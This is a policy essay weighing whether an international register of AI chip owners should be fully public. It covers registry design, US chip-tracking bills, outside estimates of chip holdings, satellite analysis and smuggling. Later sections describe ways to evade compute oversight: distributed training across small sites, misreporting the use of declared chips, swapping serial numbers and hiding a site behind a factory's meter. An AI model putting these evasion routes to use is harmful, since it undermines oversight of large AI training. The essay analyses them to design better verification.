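# Should a Register of AI Chip Owners Be Fully Public? The Arguments For and Against

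## What a register of AI chip owners would record

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems. They are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, along with rivals such as Google's TPUs. A high-end chip costs $40,000 or more, and a leading developer connects tens of thousands of them to work on a single job. The capacity they supply is usually called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

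A chip register would be an official record of AI chips and of the companies, states or other bodies that hold them. No international register exists, but several proposals for governing powerful AI depend on one. Anyone who builds one will have to decide whether everyone or only a few officials may read it.

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and chips. The reasons for recording the chips rather than the other two are mostly practical. Data is easy to copy, and anyone can download Common Crawl, a public collection of some 250 billion web pages. Many of the important algorithms are in published papers. Chips are physical objects that only a handful of firms can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that their supply chain is narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters'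 control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

Knowing how many chips each owner holds makes it possible to estimate the largest training run each could carry out. That limit is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the running time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Fifty thousand of them, running at 40% of peak for 90 days, would perform roughly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. The registrar, the body that keeps the register, could therefore list everyone capable of a run that size. It could also compare what developers report with what they hold. A developer that declared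 a run on 10,000 chips while the register showed 60,000 in its name would need to explain the difference.

All of this shows how much computing capacity an owner has, but not how the owner uses it. A company with sixty thousand chips may use them all day to answer customers' questions. The inference also assumes that dangerous models need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or methods for spreading training across many sites, would make the approach much less attractive.

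### The life of one entry

One proposal, for an international non-profit registrar, works through the procedure from factory to shredder.

The register would start with the manufacturer, which would give each chip a unique identifier and send the registrar a record of it. Most manufacturers already issue serial numbers, but these are easy to copy or file off. Under the proposal, identifiers would therefore be hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. One option is a small tamper-resistant component that holds a secret cryptographic key. The chip could use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the signature came from that chip. Such a component costs less than a dollar as a separate part, but a thief could swap a separate part, so it would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Ordinary serial numbers would be good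 enough for the register to begin before such identifiers are ready.

When chips are sold, at least the buyer has to confirm the sale, because a seller acting alone could report chips as sold and keep them. A buyer can prove possession by having the chip sign something, but a seller has no comparable way to prove that it no longer has the chip. The proposal calls for both parties to confirm, which catches mistakes and makes the seller answerable for a false report. The update to the register is due within a set period, such as seven days. The registrar checks each party's identity once, when that party opens an account, and requires it to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

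Rentals are harder to record. Cloud companies own many of the chips and sometimes rent them out by the hour, so filling in a form for each rental would be impractical. Under the proposal, a customer would authorise the cloud company to log rentals automatically on the customer's registry account. The entry for a low-risk rental might hold only a reference number that an investigator could follow up later.

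Resales would follow the same procedure as sales, except that the registrar would stop tracking a chip once it passed to a low-risk owner. Some powerful GPUs also suit gamers and film studios, and tracking every one of them would be costly and intrusive. The registrar would keep just enough information, such as a retailer's order number, to resume tracking. If an AI company later bought up untracked chips, it would have to put them back on the register.

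An entry closes when the chip is destroyed, lost or stolen. According to the proposal, large write-offs should be rare, because old chips still fetch money and owners tend to sell them. Reporting thousands of chips destroyed at once would probably prompt an investigation. The most likely legitimate exceptions are intelligence agencies and other holders that routinely destroy equipment under strict security rules.

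To keep entries accurate, the proposal suggests a deposit of, say, 5% of the chip's price, which the registrar would repay in five yearly instalments to whoever owns the chip at the time. The deposit would be $2,000 on a $40,000 chip, repaid at $400 a year. For a cluster of 50,000 such chips it would be $100 million, enough to give a company's finance department a reason to keep the entries accurate. Random checks would find false entries, and the owner would lose part of the deposit. An unclaimed instalment would suggest that a chip had gone missing.

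### Owner, controller, user, location

"Who has the chips" covers at least four facts: who owns a chip, who controls the owner, who uses the chip, and where it is located. In a rented cluster, the owner, whoever controls the owner, the user and the chip can each be in a different place.

In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, twenty thousand chips sit in a data centre outside Oslo. An Irish company with no staff holds legal title to them, for tax and borrowing reasons. A cloud provider in Singapore owns all the shares in the Irish company, and one investor owns most of the provider. The provider rents the whole cluster for a year to an AI developer in London, whose engineers use it remotely.

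A register that recorded only owners' names would list the Irish company, which is correct but nearly useless. Somebody worried about a dangerous training run needs the name of the London developer, and somebody tracing money or hidden influence needs the name of the investor. A court that wants the machines switched off would need to be in Norway, as would a saboteur. These facts also go out of date at different rates. Title may not change for years and the building hardly ever will, but the user can change within hours.

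A buyer's name may reveal little about where chips end up. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that was a customer of Nvidia, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, which the company denies. Nvidia knew the buyer's name, but prosecutors want to establish where the chips went.

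Under the non-profit proposal, the register would record each chip's owner, beneficial owners and renter. The chip's precise location, such as which data centre it is in, could be added later. An objection to publishing locations therefore does not by itself justify withholding names.

### Who has proposed a register, and for which readers

The idea of a register dates back to at least 2023, when Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a scheme for checking that developers obey rules on large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector would use those snapshots to test the developer's account of what it did. The scheme needs a directory of chip owners because even an honest record from the declared chips would miss training on undeclared ones. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*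 (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested a registry to which makers and resellers would report transfers. Belfield put unique identifiers and a chip registry near the start of a proposed treaty under which only countries with approved AI regulation could import the best chips.

The most demanding version comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for governments to be able to halt large training runs. Under its proposal, chipmakers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global supply registry. A separate chain-of-custody database would log each finished chip's serial number, past owners, transfers, place of use and declared purpose. Inspectors could look for mismatches, such as a chip registered to one laboratory that reports activity from another region.

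Publishing the records gets little attention in this literature. Al Ramiah and colleagues design theirs for regulators and policymakers, and Shavit's directory is for an inspector. That is understandable, since a regime can catch cheats without making its records public, but it leaves open whether anyone outside government should be able to see them.

The non-profit proposal sets out four levels of access, from each state seeing only its own entries to everyone seeing everything, and concludes that full transparency "should be the default starting point". It argues that publication would leave fewer opportunities to hide dangerous uses of chips, let more people study how compute is distributed, and build public trust. Each reason gets about a clause, and the only evidence is a couple of comparisons with existing public records. As exceptions to the default, the proposal allows for delaying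 or redacting entries that might help thieves, and for withholding locations.

### The law in December 2026

The United States came fairly close to creating a partial domestic register. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 using faster 8-bit arithmetic. Belfield explains that the requirement was meant to prevent a large training run that the government neither knew about nor had authorised. It covered clusters and their possessors, but did not track individual chips between owners.

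In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made this a quarterly report. The public would not have seen the answers, because the bureau proposed the rule under the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law bars officials from publishing what a company submits in confidence unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defence. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

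Congress has since considered legislation against chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. His bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It would also have required exporters to report credible signs that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

Later drafts are less strict about method. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026, accepts several kinds of proof. An exporter could rely on periodic audits at the customer's site, attestations from a trusted company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or the chip's reply to a "ping" from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that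 arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. That can be good evidence that a chip is not in Shanghai, for example, but it doesn't show who owns the chip or who has rented it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying privately that the company could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

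The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the tracker in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 8 December House Republicans released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that includes chip-tracking requirements, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which in effect treats using a chip as separate from possessing it. The House had not yet voted, but The Business Times reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

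Both Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment could provide the basis for a register. Each would let the Commerce Department verify who owns exported chips and keep a record of every chip's location and current end-user. The Congressional Budget Office notes in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its cost estimate for the committee's version, that even firms that need no export licence would have to provide information on request. The office expects the whole bill to require about ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031.

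Huizenga's text would still fall far short of creating a public register of chip owners. It allows the department to keep the record but does not require it to. It excludes chips inside the United States, including those in the domestic data centres of the largest American AI companies. It also applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the existing confidentiality rule for export-control information, which requires officials to withhold such records from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest.

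## What "fully public" means and how much is public already

In a fully public register, anyone can read every field of every entry without giving a reason. This definition specifies who may read the register but not what it records. A fully public register that lists only company names could be less informative than a confidential one that lists serial numbers and addresses.

At the narrowest of the non-profit proposal's four levels of access, each state sees only the entries for chips on its own territory. This gives a government little that it couldn't get by passing a law, and the government would remain free to publish those entries. A wider level lets every state that has signed a treaty see all the entries through a body it chooses, such as a national AI safety institute. A still wider level gives access to vetted outsiders, who apply with a stated purpose and see the parts a review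 team approves. Researchers already get access to detailed US census records this way.

### One entry and its readers

Suppose an entry lists 20,000 Nvidia B300 chips, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, in a data centre outside Zaragoza, Spain. The legal owner is Tarn Leasing, a Dutch company. The beneficial owner is Claire Beaumont, a Canadian investor. The tenant is Halden Labs, an AI developer in London, whose lease runs until March. Tarn Leasing, Beaumont and Halden Labs are invented.

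If each state sees only its own entries, only Spanish officials can read this information, not the Dutch, Canadian or British governments. If Halden also rents clusters of the same size in Malaysia and Texas, three governments each see a third of its capacity and none sees the total. A registrar's staff could still compare what Halden reports with what it rents, but the British regulator responsible for Halden could not.

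Once all treaty states can see all entries, the British regulator can add up the three clusters, and Canada can find out what else Beaumont controls. Every other signatory can do the same, including any that regard Britain as a rival, but states outside the treaty can't see any of the entries.

Vetted outsiders would see different parts of the entry. An economist studying the concentration of compute might get the owner, the beneficial owner and the number of chips, but not the site or tenant. An electricity forecaster might get the site and the number of chips, but no names. A journalist who has heard a rumour about Beaumont would find it harder to apply, because they would have to explain a suspicion they can't yet support.

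Full publication would give all three the whole entry. People living near the site, anyone planning a burglary, and Halden's competitors could also read it. The competitors would learn how much capacity Halden has and when its lease ends.

Besides who may read the register, the registrar has to decide which fields to release, in how much detail and after how long. It could name Tarn but leave out the site. It could give the number of chips as "10,000 to 50,000" and the site as "Spain". It could wait six months, by which time Halden may have moved out, although the building will still be there. It could also let everyone read the register but require them to log in first. The register would still count as fully public, since nobody would have to give a reason, but a record of who looked up whom would deter some thieves, and probably some employees curious about their own company.

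One existing dataset combines several of these choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled a list of large groups of AI chips, called clusters, from news articles, company announcements and similar sources. According to the list's manual, *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), Epoch AI publishes names and figures for clusters outside China, but conceals the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, which can put a number off by as much as a third. It did this to protect its sources, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Some trusted researchers may get the full data on request.

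Publication is also hard to reverse, because a registrar can open a closed register later but can't retrieve copies people have made of an open one. That favours starting with narrow access wherever the effects of publishing a field are uncertain, which is the opposite of the non-profit proposal's default. This argument isn't decisive, because a hidden cluster may be dangerous now, and holders who get used to secrecy will probably lobby to keep it. The argument is also weaker for facts that soon go out of date, such as a tenant's name.

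### How outsiders estimate who owns the chips

Few companies publish a count of their AI chips, but outsiders can work out a good deal from their suppliers' accounts. Epoch AI takes the revenue Nvidia reports for its data-centre business and subtracts networking equipment, software and cloud services. It then divides the remainder by estimated average chip prices to get a number of chips.

Dividing those chips among the buyers is harder. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI averages such estimates and checks them against what the companies spend on equipment and buildings. For example, if Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue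 had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have been getting a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. That seemed implausible, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%.

They also correct for discounts. If the biggest buyers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If *h* is one half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, each dollar buys 3% to 6% more chips than average. Finally, they run the calculation many times with varied inputs and report the median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

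At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. The total leaves out the relatively few chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Most of that is Google's own TPUs, estimated at 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

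The quality of the estimates depends heavily on the owner. CoreWeave, which does little besides rent out AI chips, disclosed while preparing to list its shares that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. It then reported its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000. The estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is much less precise, ranging from 300,000 to 1.6 million.

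About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners who don't appear by name, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this group. It lists the likely members: dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects that governments promote but companies mostly own, firms that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories.

The researchers use "owner" loosely, even for the named companies. They want to know who controls the compute, and they credit a technology company with chips that it may own jointly with outside investors through a separate company. They warn against using the figures to work out anyone's assets. In the invented entry, researchers using this method might find Beaumont's cloud business, if she had one, but miss Tarn Leasing.

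### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a list of owners says little about them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
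| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the widest, although their parent companies' total holdings are fairly well known. Outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its own products. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the narrowest range, probably because it owned most of the chips it used and kept nearly all of them in two data centres in the Memphis area. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its electrical capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

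Technical papers and model documentation often omit hardware details too. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware behind at least 40% of leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has not stated in its model documentation that it trains on Huawei chips, though the press has widely reported that it does.

### What can be seen from above

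The locations of AI data centers have quickly become public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, with about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. A year later the database covered 96 sites, including some outside the United States. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

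The researchers find sites through news reports, local building permits and satellite images. They learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Once they knew which county to look in, they searched satellite images of it and recognised buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Researchers estimate how much computing a data centre does from its cooling equipment, which usually has to stand outside or on the roof because AI chips give off so much heat. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model converted this into 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the water flow listed in a permit. They can then estimate electrical power from cooling capacity, and the number of chips from power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists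 129 megawatts and 58,300 B300 chips for Meta's Aiken site, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network.

The last step depends on knowing which chips are in the building, and outsiders often don't know. On 1 November 2026 the log listed Huawei's data centre at Wuhu at 97,000 H100-equivalents, and five days later at 53,000. The building hadn't changed, and the estimate of its power had barely moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts. The compute estimate fell because the researchers, who had assumed the building held about 100,000 chips of a single Huawei model, now thought it held a mixture of four models, including 83,600 Nvidia H20s.

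Power estimates are more reliable. Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Some have been badly wrong, though. The first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the size of the building, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by an imagery analyst who had worked on that database, examines how much images alone can show. One of its two cases is a new data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the centre's steel structures were complete. But an image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what look like the steel supports were only nearing completion in August. (Khazna may have meant something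 else by "steel structures".) The company had also promised to open the centre by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

The other case is Colossus, the first of SpaceXAI's Memphis sites. The analyst inferred from the size of a new electrical substation that it could supply about 150 megawatts, and an announcement by the local utility supported this. The site had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The photographs were damaging because people could compare the number of turbines with the number allowed by a public permit.

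Neither case produced a count of chips. Ordinary satellite cameras can't see through a roof, so they miss the chips, the racks that hold them and any indoor cooling. Pictures taken during construction sometimes show the floor layout, which hints at the number of rows of racks. Smaller data centres can go unnoticed in ordinary commercial buildings, and according to the study, analysts probably couldn't reliably find even a large one without some idea of where to look. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type of chip, the quantity or the power consumption. They still seem right about type and quantity, but they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with the usual outdoor cooling.

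### Chinese holders

Some information about Chinese data centres is already public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is a full entry for a site in Inner Mongolia, with Huawei as the chip owner, 170 megawatts of power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images as part of its evidence that buildings there were running. It took a completion date from a local government announcement and lowered its chip estimate to reflect a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for racks in the area.

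Other sites are publicly known, but who owns their chips is much less clear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre of about 123,000 H100-equivalents, which makes it larger than Horinger. ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at VNET's campus. Until 30 October, the database named VNET, which runs the campus, as the owner.

Sometimes the only public information about a chip purchase comes from a leak. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An earlier report, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, did not give the order's size or the chip model, and noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan. Without the leak, outsiders might have learned of the building from satellite images without knowing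 what would go into it.

### Added disclosure

Publishing a fact can do good or harm only if it reaches somebody who didn't already know it or wasn't sure of it. Every argument about publishing a field can therefore be tested against the field's added disclosure, which is what readers would learn from it beyond what they can already find out.

Most of what the invented entry contained is already public for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Anyone can look up that Oracle owns the chips, that OpenAI is the customer, and that the site has 824 megawatts of computing power and roughly a million H100-equivalents, including about 302,000 B300s. A register would add exact numbers, the legal owner, and the terms on which OpenAI has the chips. A saboteur looking for the site or a campaigner looking for who was behind it would learn almost nothing new.

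Both sides of the debate therefore have to use the same baseline. If publishing an address adds little risk of sabotage because the address is already online, it also adds little benefit, unless publication helps some readers more than others, which it can. High-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each and take training to interpret. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies. A foreign intelligence service can pay for all this, but a local newspaper usually can't, so a free official record would help the newspaper more. It would also help an amateur thief more than a professional one.

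How much a register would add also depends on how certain the public figures already are. An official figure for Google DeepMind would add far more than one for CoreWeave, because it would replace a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents with a single number. A record that joined facts now scattered across several places would also add a lot. For example, Anthropic is widely known to rent from Google and Amazon, and many of those companies' sites have been mapped, but how much of a given site a tenant uses is often secret.

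The baseline differs by field and by holder:

| Field | Large US companies | Smaller, state and Chinese holders |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of chips | Estimated, with moderate error | Mostly lumped together, except for firms such as CoreWeave that publish figures |
| Site | Public for many of the largest | Patchy; small sites often missing |
| Chip model and number at a site | Inferred from power and purchases | Inferred with more guesswork |
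| Legal and beneficial owner | Parent company usually clear; joint ventures less so | Sometimes only a guess |
| Tenant | Main partnerships public; shares of a site often secret | Mostly unknown |
| Serial numbers and transfers | Not public | Not public |

An owner's size and nationality are only rough guides to how much is already public about its chips. In early 2025 the older list of clusters covered 43% of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Coverage of data centres has since changed too. It roughly tripled in thirteen months, so a 2025 estimate of how much a register would add to public knowledge of locations is already too high. Coverage could fall again if owners became more secretive, as the organisation feared when it hid the names of Chinese clusters.

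For now, a register would add the least information about the sites of the American tech giants, which are the examples people tend to cite. It would add the most about tenants, about the smaller cloud companies that together hold much of the remaining Nvidia compute, and about Chinese buyers, if those buyers reported to it at all.

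## The argument that publication exposes hidden dangerous use

Anyone who hides a dangerous AI project has to hide its chips too. If the register is public, thousands of people can look for those chips, and some of them may find what a small official staff overlooks. The argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous project needs a large number of AI chips.
2. Those chips leave a trace in the register, or a gap where they ought to be.
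3. Outsiders will notice some traces and gaps that the registrar misses.
4. Being noticed stops the project, or the risk of it deters people from starting one.

The first two premises support any register, public or not. Only the third is a reason to publish the register, and if the fourth is false, the third matters little.

### How many chips a project needs

Fifty thousand H100s can pass 10^26 operations within 90 days, but a developer willing to take longer needs far fewer. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 2,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in two years. In the same time, 200 of them, which fit in 25 ordinary servers, would reach 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act starts requiring safety evaluations.

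A training run can only usefully last so long, because one that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months at recent rates of progress, and at two years under a treaty that slowed progress. In four and a half months, the work of the 200 chips would take about 1,100, and the work of the 2,000 would take about 11,000.

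Rahman's main question is whether a developer could split a run among sites too small to report. In the method he models, each site trains its own copy of the AI model for a while, then all the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed and average them. They exchange so little that a 100-megabit internet connection is enough. Rahman limits each site to 16 H100-equivalents, the lowest reporting threshold in any proposal, and allows two years:

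| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed in one place | Chips needed across small sites | Number of sites | Cost of the spread-out hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 20 | 32 | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | about 200 | 544 | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | about 2,000 | 75,296 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The single-site figures come from the simple arithmetic above, and the rest are Rahman's. Splitting adds little to the cost of the smallest run but a great deal to that of the largest. Small sites also can't hold a large model, so the largest split run would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations at a single site. The bottom row is the least certain, because the largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth as many, and Rahman's formulas come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model.

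A register of individual chips would cover all of these sites, which a rule limited to large clusters would miss. Splitting a run also makes it harder to stay off the register, because a split run needs more chips. Rahman therefore recommends a chip registry with location checks, and rates it highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states. Its weak point is chips sold before the register began. Sites can mix old and new chips in one run, and Nvidia's older A100 costs about $7,000, exists in large numbers and has a lot of memory for its speed.

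The first premise is therefore sound for projects at the frontier, which need thousands or tens of thousands of chips. It is much weaker for a run of 10^25 operations, because the few hundred chips needed could come from the untracked stock that the non-profit proposal would leave with low-risk owners.

### Registered chips, hidden work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to hide large-scale work. A developer can run it on an undeclared cluster, or run it on declared chips and lie about what the chips are doing. A register helps detect the first, but the second creates no mismatch with the register because every chip is in its listed location.

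The second is also easy for a large holder. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. A company with 60,000 H100s has 526 million chip-hours a year, so to show that it had not done such a run, it would have to account for about 87% of its chips' time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. A data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors test the log, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. They expect this to be difficult, and publishing the owner's name would not make it easier.

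Rented chips appear under their owner's name unless the register also lists who rents them. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation in the United States, bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Such rentals are generally legal.

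Even a register that names tenants may not reveal who is using the chips. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Their employer had earlier rented chips through a Singapore-registered subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, Tom's Hardware reports, the Malaysian data-centre company asked its client to register in Malaysia instead. The register would then have shown a Malaysian company renting chips in Malaysia.

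### How many chips are already hidden

Smuggling is the best evidence on how well people can hide chips. Smugglers and people running a secret AI project both need to get chips out of a legitimate supply chain without anyone noticing. But smuggling is not evidence of dangerous AI projects, since the known buyers include universities and a maker of electrical appliances.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The interview doesn't name the source of the estimate, but it is close to Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips (90% range: 211,000 to 1.09 million) in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many of those chips are faster than an H100, so Epoch AI's headline figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a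 third of China's total compute.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch reduced this figure because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). With an allowance for buyers who import chips directly, this gave 700,000.

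The second method builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and inferred a stock of about 100,000 H100s from the sellers' claims. It called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

The weakest estimate is the share of smuggled chips that gets detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. If 300,000 smuggled chips were detected, the total would be 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and three million at 10%. A register would help even if only the government could read it, because officials would have a count of the chips that should be there.

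### Subtracting what is known

With such a count, a registrar can look for hidden chips by subtracting those registered and those destroyed from the total produced, then comparing the remainder with the likely error in its counts.

Suppose manufacturers have reported 20 million chips. The register lists 19.6 million in use and 300,000 destroyed, so 100,000 are missing. Suppose also that the first two counts are typically off by 1% and the third by 10%. Errors that are unrelated to each other combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

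√(200,000² + 196,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 282,000

The missing 100,000 chips could easily reflect paperwork errors, or they could really be hidden. With this much error, the registrar couldn't rule out with 95% confidence that up to about 560,000 chips were hidden, enough for eleven clusters of 50,000. The two large counts would each have to be accurate to within about 0.09%, or one chip in 1,100, for a single cluster of that size to stand out clearly, at twice the typical error.

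Publishing the register does not change these figures. A 1% error leaves an uncertainty of 282,000 chips no matter how many people read the register. Readers can reduce that uncertainty only by correcting entries.

The starting figure could also be wrong, because an employee helping smugglers could alter the factory's own records, as nacicankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*.

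Unique identifiers help a great deal, because the registrar can list the particular chips that make up the remainder and ask each chip's last owner where it went. But a chip registered in Johor and actually in Shenzhen counts as accounted for, so it never appears on that list. An inspector who reads only the labels can miss the false entry too. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who heard of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

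Today's public data is much rougher than the invented register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

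Searching for buildings would not close a gap that large. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most sites above about 10,000. A careful evader could hide a site larger than 10,000. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a site of 20,000 chips that draws about 30 megawatts and sits behind the electricity meter of a factory using at least 150 megawatts.

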